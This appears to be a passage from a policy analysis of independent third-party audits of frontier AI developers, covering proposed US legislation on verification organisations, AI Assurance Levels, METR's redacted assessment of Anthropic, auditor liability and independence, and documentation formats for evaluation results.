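The bill's sections on audits and verification would neither require nor expressly allow an IVO to accept another body's results in place of its own assessment. An IVO may subcontract parts of the work to specialists if it stays fully responsible for the report. This resembles the rule for product certifiers, but it covers work the IVO arranges itself, and the IVO must name planned subcontractors in its licence application. An IVO could still include a foreign institute's completed test among the materials it reviews.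 The Commerce Department could also order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings.

The bill requires an IVO to send a supplementary report to the department and the developer within seven days of determining that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. But the publication clause covers only the regular reports, so a hospital that had relied on the published version might not hear about the change.

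The Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which requires independent third-party audits, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A bill in the New York State Assembly would have a state office accredit verifiers and set the access developers must give them. MLex's *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems* (2026) reports that the sponsors of California's SB 813 and AB 1405 agreed to amend the bills so their standards for outside assessments work together. Similar standards would make it easier for one state to use an assessment made for another, but would not require it to.

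The proposals also differ on what should happen after a bad result, so the same report could lead to a ban under one and only advice under another. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, compares three of them. The June federal draft would let attorneys general ask a court to stop a developer. Anthropic's framework would let the government block a model that an outside assessment found too risky, and OpenAI's would give the government an advisory role.

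Even a mandatory audit may have little effect if its scope is wrong. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) points to the audits of AI hiring tools required by a 2021 New York City law, which appear to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour meaningfully. An institution that reused one of those audits would be limited to the same narrow scope.

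### AI Assurance Levels

Two outside evaluators can both conclude that a developer's safeguards work, even though one inspected the company's systems and the other mostly read what the company sent. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference visible.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system, with considerable reliance on the company's information | The best existing practice |
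| AAL-2 | A broader view of the company's risks, with more non-public information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | A fuller view of the company's systems and processes, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor in any way that matters | Not yet feasible |

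A purchasing agency could use the levels to set its requirements, accepting an AAL-1 report for a tool that drafts routine letters but asking for AAL-2 before buying one that advises on medical treatment. Brundage and colleagues recommend stronger audit requirements for government buyers in fields such as health and defence, but they do not match levels to purchases in this way.

The level describes how much confidence an audit can give, not whether the audit covered the reader's question. An excellent AAL-2 audit of how a company protects its model from theft would be little help to a benefits agency worried about the model giving wrong advice, so the agency would have to read the audit's scope as well as its level.

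Someone also has to check that an audit meets the level stated in its report, because a careless auditor could label an AAL-1 audit as AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, the body that oversees US financial auditors. Several of them work for METR and other organisations that assess AI developers, and would probably benefit from greater demand for audits. That is a reason to set up the oversight body early, though it doesn't make the levels less useful.

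METR's November work at Anthropic had some features of AAL-2, since METR staff saw internal data and interviewed employees. But METR concentrated on how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, whereas AAL-2 calls for a broad view of the company's risks.

### Confidential evidence

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

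Outsiders can read METR's estimate but can't fully check it. METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate possible. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found a rate of 1.9 times on Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. METR attributed its higher figure to data on models that Anthropic had not yet released, and a second institution would need such data to check it. Infobae also reports that METR thinks the public has to trust METR's judgement more than is ideal.

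Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. Outsiders can't test this argument either, because they can't judge how much the redacted material would help a competitor without seeing it.

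METR dealt with the gaps mainly by being open about them. It had secured the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A regulator with legal powers could use such a table to ask for specific documents, but a hospital or a foreign ministry could only lower its confidence in the conclusion.

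Outside evaluations can be published without heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. Readers have to check the redaction statement in each report, even when the same evaluator has assessed the same developer before.

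Canada's innovation department has a more general remedy. ISED advises evaluators to be as open as possible but to prepare different versions for three audiences:

- The public gets enough to understand the result, without details that would help someone misuse the model.
- Trusted bodies, such as governments and official evaluation networks, can get more sensitive material under suitable controls.
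- The developer may need everything, including the weaknesses that it has to fix.

If a set of questions is too dangerous to publish, ISED suggests explaining how the evaluators created and checked it, and perhaps adding invented examples. Readers could then partly judge whether the questions suited their purpose. ISED also advises withholding a large part of any test set, because developers may train later models on published questions.

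ISED gives examples of trusted bodies but no procedure for admitting new ones. A government institute in the international network would probably qualify, but a private certification body or a hospital might not. Each extra recipient also gives attackers another place where they could steal the material. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for accessing public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

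The FRONTIER Act offers another remedy by letting officials challenge a redaction they consider too broad. The Commerce Department would then have 30 days to review the redaction and could read the full report in private. But developers could still redact trade secrets and details of their safeguards where reasonably necessary, so a successful challenge might not reveal the evidence another institution wanted. Testing in protected hardware would have helped little with METR's assessment, which drew partly on interviews and on evidence open to several interpretations.

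### Liability for a mistaken evaluation

An evaluator that tests a chatbot for one client can estimate what an error might cost that client. If a dozen other institutions rely on the same report, the possible losses are much larger and harder to predict. A cautious evaluator may therefore limit who can use the report, or word its conclusions so carefully that they support very few decisions.

As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the FRONTIER Act would protect licensed IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophic harm from a model they had assessed. A plaintiff could sue only over death or serious physical injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had followed its legal obligations and official guidance would not count as having committed wilful misconduct.

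This protection could persuade more organisations to become IVOs, but it would also remove much of the financial pressure to be careful. The bill relies on licensing instead. An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately safe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer did not make. Revoking a licence would not compensate injured people.

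The immunity clause names only licensed IVOs, not the producer of an existing report that an IVO decides to use, such as a foreign laboratory. That producer might therefore have good reason to refuse to let the IVO use the report.

Some proposals, such as California's SB 813, would also protect developers by giving them some legal immunity if they prove that they follow safety standards (Axios, *Bill spotlight*, 2025). A favourable assessment would then affect a lawsuit brought by someone who had no part in choosing the assessor. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public.

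Brundage and colleagues suggest narrower protection for auditing and safety research done in good faith, provided auditors follow established practices. They want victims to still have someone to hold responsible. But good practice in AI auditing is still developing, so courts would have little to compare an auditor's work with.

### Dependence on developers

METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that donors fund METR, but that AI companies have given it access to their models and free credit for using them. In August 2026, METR reported commitments of about $71 million from the previous six months. With donations on this scale, METR doesn't need to please a paying client, but few evaluators could expect to raise as much.

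Outside evaluators still need companies to give them access. A company could refuse to invite an evaluator back after a critical report, and the evaluator would know this while writing. METR's reviews in May and November both criticised Anthropic, which suggests that METR did not hold back entirely. Outsiders can't tell whether METR would have been harsher with guaranteed access, or whether other evaluators have softened their findings to keep theirs.

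Ties with governments can also create dependence. METR, for example, gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. If the AI Office scored METR under its proposed system, it would be judging the independence of an organisation that advises it. Disclosing such ties, as ISED recommends, helps readers take them into account.

Legislators can reduce evaluators' dependence on developers by requiring developers to give them access. The FRONTIER Act would entitle an IVO to access the unredacted records, staff and systems it reasonably needs. The report would have to disclose any important limit on access, so readers would know what the IVO could not examine. For the annual compliance audits, the bill would bar the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other, and bar the developer from making payment depend on the result.

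The developer would still choose and pay its independent verification organization, and might look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to discourage this. They also propose waiting periods before people move between auditing and industry jobs. The New York bill would let the state bar a verifier's employees from working for a frontier developer for some time after they leave. Waiting periods make verifiers' employees less tempted to please a future employer, but may also put off skilled people who could work for a developer without any restriction.

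### Too few people to make and read evaluations

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and held around fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about 27 person-weeks spent on one question at one company. Bot Mutiny is a small blog, but its dates match other accounts.

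The number of hours is manageable, but people who can interpret the evidence are hard to find. Even METR's and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted material. An agency without such expertise would gain little from a longer report and could repeat the error of the financial auditors who collected reports on service organisations without evaluating them.

Brundage and colleagues recommend accrediting auditors by speciality and letting several organisations combine their expertise. The UK is trying to build a profession first. Both approaches will take time, and developers are changing their models quickly. The FRONTIER Act makes some allowance for a shortage by delaying the duty to hire an IVO until a year after the department first licenses one with room for a client. The government's audit office would then report every year on whether there were enough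 IVOs.

Virginia is at an earlier stage. In *Chapter 426*, the General Assembly asked a legislative commission to study whether the state should use verification organisations to assess AI, what that would cost and, if the commission recommended them, whether licensing would be feasible. The commission's report was due by 1 November 2026.

### What readers say they need

More complete records would help only if readers could find the details that matter to their decisions. While developing Evaluation Cards, Reuel and colleagues interviewed technical evaluators, AI engineers and policy specialists at nine organisations between February and April 2026. The abstract gives 10 interviews, but the main text describes 12 participants, seven labelled technical and five policy, so 12 is probably correct.

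The interviews distinguished "blocking" details, which people need before they can use a result, from "enriching" ones, which are useful but not essential. The main text doesn't list which details belong in each group. It does report what the participants raised:

- All the policy participants raised provenance (who reported a result).
- Nearly all the technical evaluators, and most policy participants, wanted to know whether someone else could repeat the test.
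- Policy participants were the main group to ask for enough documentation to interpret a score.
- Both groups wanted to know whether scores from different sources were comparable.

Missing provenance details may therefore well stop people in policy work from using a record, although someone can raise a concern and still use a record that doesn't resolve it. Twelve people are also too few to represent regulators, certifiers and purchasers in general.

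Policy participants said that people in their field have little time to piece together technical results and need clear conclusions. Reuel and colleagues responded with two views of the same record. The research view lists missing settings and differences between tests, while the summary describes in plain language what a benchmark measures, its main weakness and whom it is for. For example, a missing prompt template appears in the summary as a statement that nobody has documented how the evaluators prompted the model.

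An official could use the summary to reject an unsuitable record quickly. Accepting a record from the summary alone would be riskier, because the summary reduces the explanation of a metric to a sentence such as "Higher scores rank higher". The official might not realise that the marking method was unsuited to the decision. One participant said the cards saved a great deal of time, but Reuel and colleagues have not yet systematically studied how people use them.
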